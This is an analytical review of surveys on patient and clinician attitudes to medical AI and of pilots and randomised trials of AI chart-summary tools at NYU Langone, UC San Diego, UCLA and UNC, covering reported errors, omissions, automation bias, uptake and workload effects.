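Patients are also less likely to find out about AI chart summaries than about AI scribes. A scribe has to record the conversation, so the patient may notice it or hear the doctor mention it, but a doctor can read a chart summary before the patient arrives. In the same survey, 16% of adults said that a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said that none had, and 46% were not sure. Yam and colleagues also found that 63% would like more say over whether providers use AI in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say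 they had.

Wanting disclosure does not necessarily mean distrusting AI. Pew also asked the same sample whether AI for things like diagnoses and treatments will make patients' health better or worse. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report those answers by age, and Pew Research Center's *Most Americans across demographic groups say it is highly important* does the same for the answers on disclosure.

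| Age | Disclosure is extremely or very important | AI will lead to better health | AI will lead to worse health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 68% | 31% | 45% |
| 65 and over | 76% | 42% | 26% |
| All adults | 72% | 37% | 36% |

The oldest group wanted disclosure the most and was also more hopeful about AI than the under-30s, which suggests that wanting disclosure is not simply a sign of distrust. Patients may well expect a hospital to tell them about its summary tool as it would about any new procedure. The survey doesn't show whether telling patients about the tool makes them trust it more or less.

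### One in four, or more than half?

Two surveys published within six weeks of each other in autumn 2026 appear to conflict on how comfortable Americans are with medical AI. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Stanford-led survey, about a quarter of adults were comfortable with healthcare providers using AI and nearly a third were neutral. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in a Gallup poll, over half of adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them.

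Gallup found more comfort with AI than the Stanford-led team did, even though Gallup's question gave AI a larger role. An obvious explanation is the promise that a clinician can overrule the AI, and other surveys allow a rough test of this.

The firm SSRS polled 1,007 adults in January 2026 for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center. Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference software to hospitals, published *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension*, which reports how comfortable patients were with AI doing various tasks "completely on its own".

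| Survey | What people were asked about | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Handler and colleagues | Comfortable with healthcare providers using AI | About 25% |
| Yam and colleagues, for Pew | Comfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment | 30% |
| SSRS | Open to AI as part of their care | 42% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Comfortable with AI diagnosing and recommending treatment on its own | 48% |
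| Vaidya, on Gallup | Comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician can review and override them | Over half |

Most of the table fits the explanation. People reported less comfort in the surveys whose questions promised no oversight than in Gallup's. The SSRS figure may be higher than the first two because people can be "open" to something without being comfortable with it. When Pew gave respondents a choice about translation between patients and staff, 52% wanted AI with a human doing the final review, and 26% were happy for AI to work alone.

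Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) describes an experiment on which features make people choose an AI-assisted visit. The AI's accuracy mattered most, but the presence of a clinician raised the likelihood of choosing the visit by 18.4%. Applied to the Stanford-led survey's 25%, that increase gives about 43% if it means percentage points, or about 30% if it is relative. This calculation is crude because choosing a visit is different from feeling comfortable, but on either reading oversight alone doesn't raise the figure from a quarter to more than half.

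The neutral answers could explain the rest of the difference. If the people who chose the middle option had been forced to take sides and had split evenly, comfort in the Stanford-led survey would have risen from 25% to about 41%. Adding 18 points for oversight would bring it to 59%. Two differences in the question could therefore be enough to produce both results from the same population.

The Wolters Kluwer row is hard to reconcile with Pew's findings. Its question explicitly ruled out human oversight, yet 48% of respondents were comfortable. The gap with Pew is wider for insurance. Wolters Kluwer found 57% of patients comfortable with AI deciding on coverage by itself, while Pew found 5% open to AI deciding claims without human review. The answer options explain part of this gap, since a Pew respondent who could accept AI working alone might still have preferred the option with a human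 reviewer. But 46% of Pew's respondents wanted AI to have no part in these decisions, so at most 54% could have accepted it in any form, which is still below 57%. The two surveys must have reached different kinds of people or differed in some other way unrelated to oversight.

Question wording could therefore explain the gap between the Stanford-led survey and Gallup's, but the samples also differ enough to matter, so it would be wrong to conclude that wording is the cause.

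### What doctors think patients think

Gallup also polled clinicians. In *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, Yesil (2026) reports that 36% of primary care clinicians believed their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 points below the figure for patients, which would be about 56%.

In Thompson (2026), *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, the 36% is the share of clinicians who thought their patients were comfortable with AI. The headline suggests that it measures clinicians' own comfort, but a clinician could be comfortable with AI and still think her patients were not. The figure also depends on what kind of AI use the clinicians had in mind. If they were picturing AI without oversight, their estimate was close to what Pew found.

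Yesil adds that 89% of the providers had used AI in the past year, for tasks such as checking medications, gathering symptoms and drafting administrative text, and 20% had formal training in it. Like the RCP's respondents, most were using AI without formal training.

### Who is more comfortable

Men are more comfortable with medical AI than women are. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 61% of male patients and 36% of female patients were comfortable with AI diagnosing and recommending treatment on its own, and men were more comfortable than women with every task. Pew found that men were more positive than negative about the effect of AI on patients' health. Women were somewhat more likely than men to say that being told about AI use was highly important (74% to 68%). Women were therefore both less enthusiastic about AI and more likely to want to be told about it, a pattern that did not hold across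 age groups.

Income and education matter at least as much. Yam and colleagues found that 55% of upper-income adults expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with a quarter of lower-income adults. In the Stanford-led survey, 46.3% of college graduates favoured doctors using AI for second opinions, compared with 14.6% of people who had not finished high school. Handler and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by political affiliation, insurance status or overall health after correcting for the number of comparisons.

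Differences by race are harder to interpret. Asian adults were the most open to AI in several of the tasks Pew Research Center asked about, including insurance decisions, and the least likely to call disclosure highly important (62%, compared with 75% of White adults), but Pew's Asian sample includes only English speakers. Black adults were less likely than White adults to want to be told when AI explains lab results (65% compared with 84%). Greater satisfaction with AI does not explain this gap, since the share of Black adults who expect AI to worsen patients' health has risen by 12 points since 2022. More Black adults also answered "not sure" on disclosure (15% compared with 7%).

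People who have used AI for their own health trust it far more than people who haven't. About a third of respondents in the Stanford-led survey had done so, and 36.6% of them trusted AI "a lot" or "a great deal" to interpret lab or imaging results, compared with 10.4% of the other respondents. Handler and colleagues point out that people who already like AI may be more likely to try it. Differences in education also complicate the comparison, since 46.5% of college graduates had used AI for healthcare versus 22.9% of high school graduates.

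Changes over time give some reason to doubt that using AI is enough to make people favor it in health care. In August 2024, Pew Research Center found that 33% of American adults had ever used an AI chatbot, and by June 2026 it found 51% using one. Over roughly the same period, SSRS found that the share of adults open to AI in their care fell from 52% to 42%, and the share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Young adults in particular have become more pessimistic. The share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026.

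The trend isn't clear, though. Vaidya reports from the Gallup poll that patients are becoming more comfortable with AI in diagnosis and treatment decisions, and Pew's overall figures on health outcomes have barely moved since 2022. Perhaps people are becoming more favorable toward AI that a doctor supervises but less favorable toward AI in general. This is speculation, because no survey here asked the same people about both over time.

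### From AI in general to record summaries

The AMA's is the only one of these surveys to report a question about record summaries. The others come closest with the questions below.

| Survey | Closest question to record summaries | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AMA | Whether doctors generate chart summaries with AI | Use |
| RCP | Whether the doctor's organisation has an LLM in the patient record | Availability |
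| Yam and colleagues, August | Whether patients should be told when AI takes notes | Demand for disclosure |
| Yam and colleagues, October | Whether AI may explain lab results, alone or with human review | Acceptance |
| Handler and colleagues | How far people trust AI to interpret lab or imaging results | Trust |
| Wolters Kluwer | Whether patients are comfortable with AI analysing test results and ordering treatment | Comfort |
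| SSRS | Whether people are open to AI as part of their care | Acceptance |
| Vaidya, on Gallup | Whether people are comfortable with AI decisions that a clinician can override | Conditional comfort |

People may well be more relaxed about summaries than the general figures suggest. *Healthcare exceptionalism in patient perspectives on AI* (2026) compared comfort with AI in healthcare and elsewhere. Attitudes to healthcare AI were closer to attitudes to newer and riskier kinds, such as self-driving cars, than to familiar kinds such as fraud alerts. Someone who hears "AI in healthcare" and imagines a machine making decisions might not object to one that condenses old notes for a doctor. Pew's results point the same way, since about half of adults or more would accept AI analysing or explaining scans and lab tests if a human reviewed its work, and fewer would accept it making diagnoses.

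The closest evidence on summaries written for patients is mixed. In the Stanford-led survey, 88.4% of respondents thought a clinician could explain their care plan better than a chatbot could. But many people use chatbots for similar help. Among American adults who use chatbots, Pew Research Center found that 39% use them to understand lab results and 42% to learn more about a diagnosis. Each group makes up about one in five American adults.

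The finding about oversight is the hardest to apply to chart summaries. People who say they are comfortable with AI as long as a clinician reviews it presumably imagine a clinician who could spot a mistake. That is plausible for a diagnosis, because the doctor can examine the patient and look at the test results. But a doctor reading a chart summary often has no time to open the notes and so can't see what is missing. A patient could accept AI summaries on the condition that her doctor checks them, without ever learning that the doctor read only the summary.

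## Clinicians who tried chart summaries at NYU Langone

In November 2024, 22 clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York started seeing an AI summary whenever they opened an outpatient's chart. An early version of Epic's tool used a GPT-4 model to write the summaries from notes already in the record. The clinicians were judging text about patients they were about to see, whereas people who answer national surveys mostly have to imagine medical AI. Silberlust and colleagues, who ran the pilot, believe it was the first in the outpatient clinics of a large academic health system to combine time records with clinicians' feedback. Such tools have since spread quickly, and Epic reported in early 2026 that clinicians were using its chart summary feature more than 16 million times a month.

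The volunteers came from nine specialties. The largest groups were cardiologists (five) and internists (four). Silberlust and colleagues used Epic's usage logs to measure how long each clinician spent reviewing charts before the launch (August to October 2024) and after it (December to February). Clinicians could use a feedback button to tick one or more of seven comments on any summary. After a month, all 22 answered a survey.

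### Ratings after one month

In the survey, clinicians rated the tool on five qualities. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published counts with the Wilson method, a standard formula for percentages in small samples.

| Quality | Rated good or better | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 78% to 99% |
| Accuracy | 19 of 22 (86.4%) | 67% to 95% |
| Relevance | 16 of 22 (72.8%) | 52% to 87% |
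| Usefulness | 15 of 22 (68.2%) | 47% to 84% |
| Completeness | 13 of 22 (59.1%) | 39% to 77% |

With 22 people, each answer changes a result by 4.5 percentage points. If these clinicians were a random sample of their colleagues, the share of all clinicians who would rate accuracy as good could plausibly be anywhere between two-thirds and 95%. They were volunteers, though, so the real uncertainty is larger. "Good" was also the middle of five options from "poor" to "excellent", so a lukewarm answer counts as favourable.

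The gap between safety and completeness is harder to attribute to chance, because the same people rated both. At least eight of them must have rated safety as good and completeness as less than good. The evidence for a real difference would be weakest if nine clinicians rated safety higher and one rated completeness higher, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. The eight or more clinicians apparently thought an incomplete summary could still be safe. Perhaps they expected to read the notes anyway, or perhaps they considered a false statement more dangerous than a missing one.

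Of the 22, 64% said they would prefer to work at a practice that offered the tool and 55% said it saved them time, but only 32% said it improved their overall efficiency. Only 18% had put text from a summary into their own notes.

### Complaints about individual summaries

Sixteen clinicians used the feedback button, commenting on 444 summaries.

| Comment | Summaries |
|---|---|
| Useful and accurate | 269 (61%) |
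| Too short or missed important information | 86 (19%) |
| Too long or included irrelevant information | 80 (18%) |
| Took too long to generate | 44 (10%) |
| Difficult to follow or confusing | 15 (3%) |
| Inaccurate or made-up information | 13 (3%) |
| References did not match the summary | 0 |

Clinicians rated completeness lowest in the survey, and their most common complaint in the feedback was that a summary was too short or had missed something. They made that complaint nearly seven times as often as they reported false information.

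Clinicians chose which summaries to comment on, so neither figure is an error rate. The 17 clinicians with full usage logs had 7,924 visits in the three months after the launch, and 444 is about 6% of that. The comments could make the tool look worse than it was if clinicians wrote mostly when a summary annoyed them, or better if they missed errors.

Experience with other tools suggests that unnoticed errors are common. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 5% of ChatEHR users at Stanford gave feedback, two-thirds of it positive. The researchers also ran an automated check on 719 ChatEHR summaries and estimated an average of 2.33 statements per summary that the record contradicted or did not support. Feedback can also decline over time. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel,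 2025) describes a European university hospital that extended an AI assistant from 28 physicians to more than a thousand users and then received less feedback than during the pilot.

At NYU Langone, informatics leaders, Epic engineers and clinicians reviewed all 13 reports of false information. In several cases, the summary was right and the clinician had overlooked something in the record. The reviewers marked two errors as potentially dangerous. One summary gave the wrong date for an earlier endoscopy, and the other wrongly described a patient as not taking anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots.

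Both errors could affect treatment. Doctors often use the date of the last endoscopy to schedule the next one, so a wrong date can delay it. A doctor who thinks a patient isn't taking an anticoagulant might prescribe a painkiller that makes serious bleeding more likely, or start a second anticoagulant. Silberlust and colleagues don't explain how the second error arose. Perhaps the notes the model received didn't mention the drug, and the model wrote that the patient wasn't taking it.

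### Ten physicians in San Diego

The ten physicians at UC San Diego Health who tried Epic's tool a few months earlier, six in emergency medicine and four in primary care, had similar complaints. They used it in a test environment in August and September 2024, before its launch, so nobody relied on the summaries to treat patients. Kahl and colleagues report that the physicians marked 133 of 208 summaries positive and 75 negative, and commented on 147.

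Two specialists in clinical informatics then sorted the comments by theme, and a comment could count under several. Besides the 46 complaints of missing information and 5 of false information, they counted 71 instances of praise, 20 complaints of confusing information and 17 of irrelevant information.

Some of the omissions were serious. One summary didn't mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes the tool had summarised. Another left out a severe premenstrual disorder for which the patient's medication had recently changed. The physician asked whether the model was biased against reporting symptoms that affect women, though one case isn't enough to tell.

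Physicians sometimes rated a summary positively and then described its faults in the written comments. Some of the 269 summaries that NYU Langone's clinicians marked as useful and accurate may therefore have had gaps too.

Overall approval was similar in both places, at 61% of rated summaries in New York and 64% in San Diego. *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice* describes a 2025 pilot of a chart review tool for hospital inpatients. In that pilot, 26 clinicians rated 172 of 783 summaries and labelled 62% of these "helpful without errors". The three pilots used different tools and rating forms, so the similar results are partly luck, but clinicians in each pilot found fault with more than a third of the summaries they rated.

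### Do omissions really outnumber fabrications?

Users in both Epic pilots complained about missing information far more than about false information. The difference nearly disappeared in two other studies, in which people examined the summaries more closely.

| Study | How people found the faults | Missing information | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silberlust and colleagues | Optional feedback during clinic work | 86 of 444 summaries | 13 of 444 summaries |
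| Kahl and colleagues | Written comments during a test | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| Breast surgery pilot | Clinicians correcting the summaries | 45% of cases | 40% of cases |
| Williams and colleagues | Reviewers looking for errors | 47 of 100 summaries | 42 of 100 summaries |

The 40% in the breast surgery pilot, *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, includes all cases with errors that clinicians had to correct, and some of those errors may not have been false statements. The 42% in the study by Williams and colleagues includes only hallucinations. Even so, the pattern suggests that readers in a busy clinic miss many false statements. An invented detail usually looks plausible, and readers have to open the notes to discover it's wrong.

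A large evaluation of Epic's summaries for inpatients also found many more false statements than users report. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the study, which Bodanki and colleagues conducted in a system of seven hospitals. An automated detector broke 671 summaries into 40,452 statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. The detector had agreed with physicians on 97% of statements in a small validation set, so some of the flags are probably false alarms, but not most of them.

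Readers probably also miss omissions. In the systematic search by Lin and colleagues, 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed.

The complaints therefore undercount both kinds of error, and a ratio of seven or nine to one reflects what readers notice more than what the summaries contain. Omissions still seem to be the more common fault. The summaries in the seven-hospital study drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes, which made gaps unavoidable. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compares 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Reviewers rated the physicians' versions as more complete but found no significant difference in correctness.

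Clinicians may also mind omissions more than false statements. CT Lin's notes, *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (2026), cover a talk at Epic's August 2026 user meeting about Hartford's trial of chart summaries. Hospital staff were delighted with drafts of the hospital course, but outpatient clinicians soon stopped using their version, which they found incomplete and less relevant rather than wrong. One summary mentioned a patient's weight loss but not the lung mass on a scan, because the tool had no access to the radiology report. The clinician considered the summary misleading, though the weight loss was real. Hartford shelved the outpatient tool, and Epic plans major additions to it.

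### Skipping the notes

Five of the 22 clinicians surveyed at NYU Langone (22.7%; 95% interval, 10% to 43%) said they sometimes skipped the full-length notes because of the summary. This question comes closest in the survey to measuring reliance, but the answers don't show whether the clinicians' trust in the tool was justified.

The clinicians may have had good reason to trust the summaries. Before they had summaries, the quicker reviewers in the pilot spent less than two minutes per visit on the chart, too little time to read years of notes. A summary may have replaced notes that they would have skimmed or never opened. An outpatient doctor may also know a returning patient well enough to notice when something important is missing. Most of the 22 clinicians thought the summaries were accurate.

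But a clinician who skips the notes depends on the summary being complete, and these clinicians rated the summaries lowest on completeness. A clinician who read only the summary would also have missed the false statement about anticoagulants, unless the patient happened to mention the drug. Silberlust and colleagues worry about over-reliance and suggest that hospitals monitor how people use the tool and highlight uncertain statements. The underlying risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its mistakes. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that NYU Langone has also studied this bias in hospital course summaries.

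Settling the question would require knowing which notes the five clinicians skipped and whether those notes contained anything that should have changed the visit. It would also help to know how the five rated completeness. If they were among the 13 who rated it as good, skipping notes was consistent with their own judgement, though that judgement could be wrong.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), a Romanian survey of 126 health professionals, found that regular AI users who trusted the output more said they checked less of it line by line (a correlation of −0.31). These 56 regular users used AI at least weekly for clinical documents, mostly ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries, and said they checked an average of 70% of the output. Less checking would be reasonable if the more trusting users had tools or tasks with fewer errors, but the survey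 didn't measure accuracy. Nearly two-thirds of the regular users had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

In the seven-hospital study, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on Epic's inpatient summaries with little verification. If the detector was roughly right about the false statements, many of those clinicians trusted the summaries too much. NYU Langone used a different tool with an unknown error rate, so the same conclusion may not apply to the five who skipped notes. But because the summaries may well be incomplete, skipping the notes is hard to defend for any visit where one missing fact could change the decision.

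### Time spent in the chart

Five clinicians saw too few patients for Epic to report their times in every month, which left 17. The average time these 17 spent reviewing the chart fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds. Eleven got faster and six got slower. The drop in average time was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), so a change this large would not be unusual if the tool had no effect.

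The 18-second saving also weights all clinicians equally, however many patients each saw. Weighting the published group averages by visits instead gives a saving of only about 10 seconds per visit.

Almost all of the reduction came from the six clinicians who had been spending more than 3.4 minutes per visit, the institution's average.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 slower reviewers | 5 min 58 s | 5 min 9 s | −49 s |
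| 11 faster reviewers | 1 min 57 s | 1 min 56 s | −1 s |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and Silberlust and colleagues suggest that hospitals might offer the tool first to clinicians who spend longest on charts. That would make sense, since someone who takes two minutes has little time to save. But as they acknowledge, regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. A clinician who saw unusually complicated patients in the autumn would be put in the slower group and then probably speed up in the winter, with or without AI.

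A simple model shows how little temporary variation this would take. Suppose each clinician has a steady review time, T, and each three-month average differs from it by a random amount, e. If the tool does nothing, a regression of the change in time on the starting time has an expected slope of:

slope = −Var(e) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

In the pilot, clinicians saved an additional 8.6 seconds for every extra minute of baseline time, a slope of −0.143. Random variation alone would produce that slope if it made up about 14% of the variance in clinicians' baseline times, which is not much for a comparison of one season with another.

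Regression to the mean should also have slowed the faster reviewers, but on average they didn't slow down. It can explain why the two groups changed by different amounts, but not the overall fall of 18 seconds, which could be due to the tool, the season or chance.

Less time in the chart isn't necessarily an improvement. Clinicians may be finding the important facts sooner or just reading less, and the logs don't show which. The six clinicians who got slower may have been waiting for summaries to load or checking them against the notes, and the checking would be worthwhile. Separating the tool's effect on review time from the season's requires a comparison group without the tool. *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, a randomised trial of 284 UCLA physicians registered by Mafi and Lukac, includes such a group.

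## The UCLA trial of chart summaries in outpatient clinics

In early 2026, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran a randomised trial of Epic's outpatient chart summaries. Unlike the NYU Langone pilot, it had a comparison group. Clinicians with the tool reported less mental effort and less burnout, but they ignored most of the summaries and rated the tool poorly. Chin, Zhu and colleagues posted the results as a preprint in August 2026, and Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports the main figures.

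### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 284 clinicians from 42 specialties. Each had to hold at least one half-day clinic a week and complete a survey before joining. Trainees could not take part, but nurse practitioners and physician assistants could. Half of the participants got the tool for 90 days and the other half worked as usual.

Mafi and Lukac, who led the trial, tried to make the two groups similar. Because AI scribes also reduce workload, the researchers randomised clinicians with a scribe licence separately from those without one. They also used covariate-constrained randomisation, in which a computer compares many possible ways of dividing the participants and picks one that balances chosen characteristics, in this case task load and chart review time before the trial.

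Syfrah (2026), which reproduces the trial's registry entry, reports that the tool picked recent notes automatically, though clinicians could choose the notes themselves. It could take in at most 24,000 characters or 30 notes. The character limit is about 4,000 words, or 7% of the median chart in Patterson's emergency departments. Using the tool was optional. The summaries were not meant for pasting into clinical notes, and the software did not store them in the chart. Clinicians had a training module and a tip sheet, and could bring questions to weekly meetings for the first three weeks.

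The main outcome was the task load of "pre-charting", or reading a patient's record to prepare for a visit. Clinicians rated its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort from 0 to 100 each, for a total score from 0 to 400. They gave these ratings at the start and again after 90 days. Other outcomes included time in the chart, burnout, usability, satisfaction with the tool and patients' ratings of their care. Mafi and Lukac do not list a trust scale among the outcomes, so any evidence the trial provides about trust is indirect.

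### How often clinicians used the summaries

The software generated 74,474 summaries, and clinicians interacted with 14.2% of them, or about 10,600. The 142 clinicians in the group each interacted with an average of roughly 75 summaries over 90 days, slightly more than one per weekday. Use fell during the trial. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| | First month | Third month |
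|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who used the tool | 88.7% (126 of 142) | 66.2% (94 of 142) |
| Summaries they interacted with | 21.5% | 10.5% |

Some clinicians stopped using the tool, and the others used it more selectively. Assuming every clinician received the same number of summaries, those still using the tool interacted with about 24% of theirs in the first month and 16% in the third.

Most of the decline in use appears to have come early, although Yesil Science writes that clinicians abandoned the tool "in droves". If the software produced the same number of summaries each month, the three-month average of 14.2% implies a second-month rate of about 10.6%, almost the same as the third month's. Clinicians may have tried out the new tool, with weekly meetings to encourage them, and then settled into using it occasionally.

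The 14.2% figure is also hard to interpret because Yesil Science does not explain what counted as an interaction. If the full text appeared when clinicians opened the chart, as it did at NYU Langone, they could have read it without clicking, and the share of summaries they read would be higher than 14.2%. If they had to click to see the text, the share would be at most 14.2%.

Automatic generation also makes use look low. A clinician who sees 20 patients a day and opens the summary for three of them uses the tool every day, but leaves 85% of its summaries unopened. The AI assistant that Yuksel describes at a European hospital answered only when asked a question, so it produced no unwanted summaries. More than half of its clinicians used it at least weekly over five months. That figure can't be compared directly with the 14.2% at UCLA, which is a share of summaries rather than clinicians.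 Two-thirds of the UCLA group were still using their tool in the third month.

### What changed

| Outcome | Result with the tool | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Task load of pre-charting | 27.4 points lower | 0 to 400 |
| Burnout | 0.20 points lower | 4-point scale |
| Work exhaustion | 0.24 points lower | 4-point scale |
| Time per charting encounter | 1.2 seconds less | |
| Net Promoter Score | −22 | −100 to +100 |
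| Raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations | 57.1% | |

The first four results are presumably differences from the control group, since the trial was designed to make that comparison. Yesil Science reports them without confidence intervals, so their precision is unknown. Because work exhaustion is one component of the burnout score, those two results are not independent.

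A fall of 27.4 points averages about 7 points out of 100 on each of the four ratings. An overlapping team (Lukac, Turner and colleagues) had earlier randomised 238 outpatient physicians to one of two AI scribes or to usual care, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of such studies, reports that task load fell by 39.9 points with one scribe and 31.7 with the other. Chart summaries therefore had about 70% of the effect of the first scribe and 86% of the effect of the second. The comparison is rough, because the researchers adapted the questions to pre-charting for the later trial. The effect of the summaries is still surprisingly large, since a scribe drafts a note that the physician would otherwise have to write, and the UCLA clinicians did not use most of their summaries.

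The time saved was negligible. At 1.2 seconds per chart, a clinician with 524 summaries would have saved about ten minutes in three months. Even if all the saving came from charts where clinicians interacted with the summary, it would be only 8.5 seconds per chart. The 18 seconds that Silberlust and colleagues measured at NYU Langone now look more like an effect of chance or the season. However, the two teams measured time differently, and NYU Langone's clinicians were more enthusiastic about new technology than most.

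The Net Promoter Score, the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, was well below the +11.8 that Souaid and colleagues recorded for ChatGPT among a few hospital clinicians. Yesil Science overstates the result when it says clinicians "hated" using the tool, because even someone who rates it 6 out of 10 counts as a detractor. For example, 24% promoters, 30% passives and 46% detractors would give a score of −22, even though more than half of the clinicians rated the tool 7 or higher.

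### Less burden with little use

It is odd that a tool can noticeably reduce the burden of pre-charting when clinicians ignore it for six patients out of seven. Suppose a clinician's task load score were simply the average effort of all her charts. For the average to fall by 27.4 points when she used summaries for 14.2% of them, each summary she used would have to reduce the effort by:

27.4 / 0.142 = 193 points

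The figure would be 261 out of a possible 400 points at the third month's rate of 10.5%, which is closer to the time of the final survey. A summary that saves a few seconds could hardly account for a figure that large. Either clinicians were reading many summaries without interacting with them, or their answers reflected something other than the average chart.

The clinicians knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. Those with the tool may have assumed that it was making their preparation easier. Those without it had volunteered for a trial of a new tool and then not received it, and disappointment may have made their usual work feel more burdensome. The results fit this explanation fairly well, because self-reported outcomes improved while time in the chart barely changed.

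But a clinician who reads a summary first may spend the same three minutes on the chart and find them less tiring, because she knows what to look for. Studies of AI scribes have raised a similar possibility. RheumNow's *Modest Benefits with AI Scribes on EHR Documentation* (2026) covers a study at five American hospitals, and one of the study's researchers thought the modest time savings were unlikely to account fully for the changes in burnout.

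The low ratings also make it less likely that enthusiasm for the tool biased clinicians' answers about their workload, since it should have raised their ratings of the tool too. Disappointment in the control group could still have affected the results, because it doesn't require anyone to like the tool after using it. The scores for each group would help test this. Disappointment would be a likely cause if most of the 27.4-point difference came from a rise in the control group, but a much weaker explanation if it came from a fall among clinicians with the tool.

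Another possibility is that the summaries helped with a few difficult charts. A clinician might ignore the summary for a patient she saw last month and open it for a new patient with 300 notes. When she rates how demanding her preparation is in a survey, she may think of the new patient. The small average time saving doesn't rule this out. NYU Langone's slower reviewers cut their time by 49 seconds per visit, and if UCLA's clinicians saved that much on one chart in 40 and nothing on the others, their average saving would be about 1.2 seconds.

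The tool's length limit is a reason for doubt, because the tool covers the longest charts least completely. The researchers could check by comparing charts where clinicians used the summary with charts where they didn't. They also planned to adjust their analysis for how complex each clinician's patients were, which could show whether the benefit was greater for people with harder charts.

It probably helped that UCLA clinicians could ignore the tool. A clinician who disliked a summary could close it and read the notes, so a bad summary wasted little time. Knowing that a summary was available on a difficult day may also have made the work feel lighter, though no reported result tests this. In contrast, *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a pilot in which AI wrote the patient's history for the clinician's own note,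 and it did not clearly reduce cognitive load. The researchers attributed this to the corrections clinicians had to make, missing detail, changes to the workflow and differing preferences about format. Adjusting the output to suit each clinician also added work.

I think the 27.4 points partly reflect expectations and partly reflect real help with difficult charts, but the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

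### Is low use a sign of low trust?

Yesil Science argues that distrust drove clinicians away, because people who worry about inaccurate information must double-check every summary. It cites the 57.1% who raised concerns, but those concerns were about "inaccurate information or tool limitations", so the figure would include a clinician who believed every summary but complained that the tool read only 30 notes. The 57.1% also can't be a share of all 142 clinicians, since 81 of them would be 57.0% and 82 would be 57.7%. It must describe a smaller group, and if only people with complaints answered, it overstates how common the concerns were.

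Clinicians may also have had little need for the summaries, because outpatient doctors often know their returning patients and wrote many of the notes themselves. Or the tool may have fitted badly into their work, since they could not use its text in their own notes and had to go back to the record for any details they needed to document. At NYU Langone, some clinicians complained that summaries took too long to appear.

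| Reason for low use | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Distrust | Clinicians who worried about accuracy used the tool less than those who didn't |
| Lack of need | Clinicians used it more for new patients than for returning ones |
| Poor fit with the workflow | Use rose when summaries loaded faster or were easier to reach |

The reported results include none of these comparisons, so they cannot separate the three reasons. The researchers could make the first two comparisons from survey answers and usage logs. The third would require changing the tool, ideally for only some clinicians.

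Low use is therefore weak evidence of low trust. A clinician who trusts the summaries may rarely open them because she knows her patients, while one who distrusts them may open every summary out of curiosity and check each line against the notes.

The fall in use after the first month is more informative than the low average, because by then clinicians had seen what the tool could do. Many evidently decided that it was not worth opening for most patients. They may have been judging its usefulness more than its accuracy, as Hartford's outpatient clinicians seem to have done. But the two are hard to separate when the fault is an omission, since a summary that leaves out a lung mass is both less useful and less safe to depend on.

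Yesil Science reports no error rate for the UCLA summaries, so it is also unclear whether any distrust was justified.

### The Evidently trial

A second randomised trial, at the University of North Carolina (UNC), tests a chart summary tool from the company Evidently. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden* describes a plan to enrol 150 outpatient specialists and give half of them the tool at once, while the others work as usual for eight weeks before getting it. Participants report their workload and the time and effort they spend in the record, and those with early access also rate the tool's usability. The trial excludes anyone who took part in an earlier Evidently pilot, which should keep out some people who already like the tool.

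The UNC participants know which group they are in, as UCLA's did, so expectations could affect their answers in the same way. Control clinicians might be less disappointed if they know they will get the tool in eight weeks. The usage data should be easier to interpret. Using the tool is voluntary, and according to Tundra Space's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden* (2026), the company's logs may count how many times clinicians use it and for how many patients.

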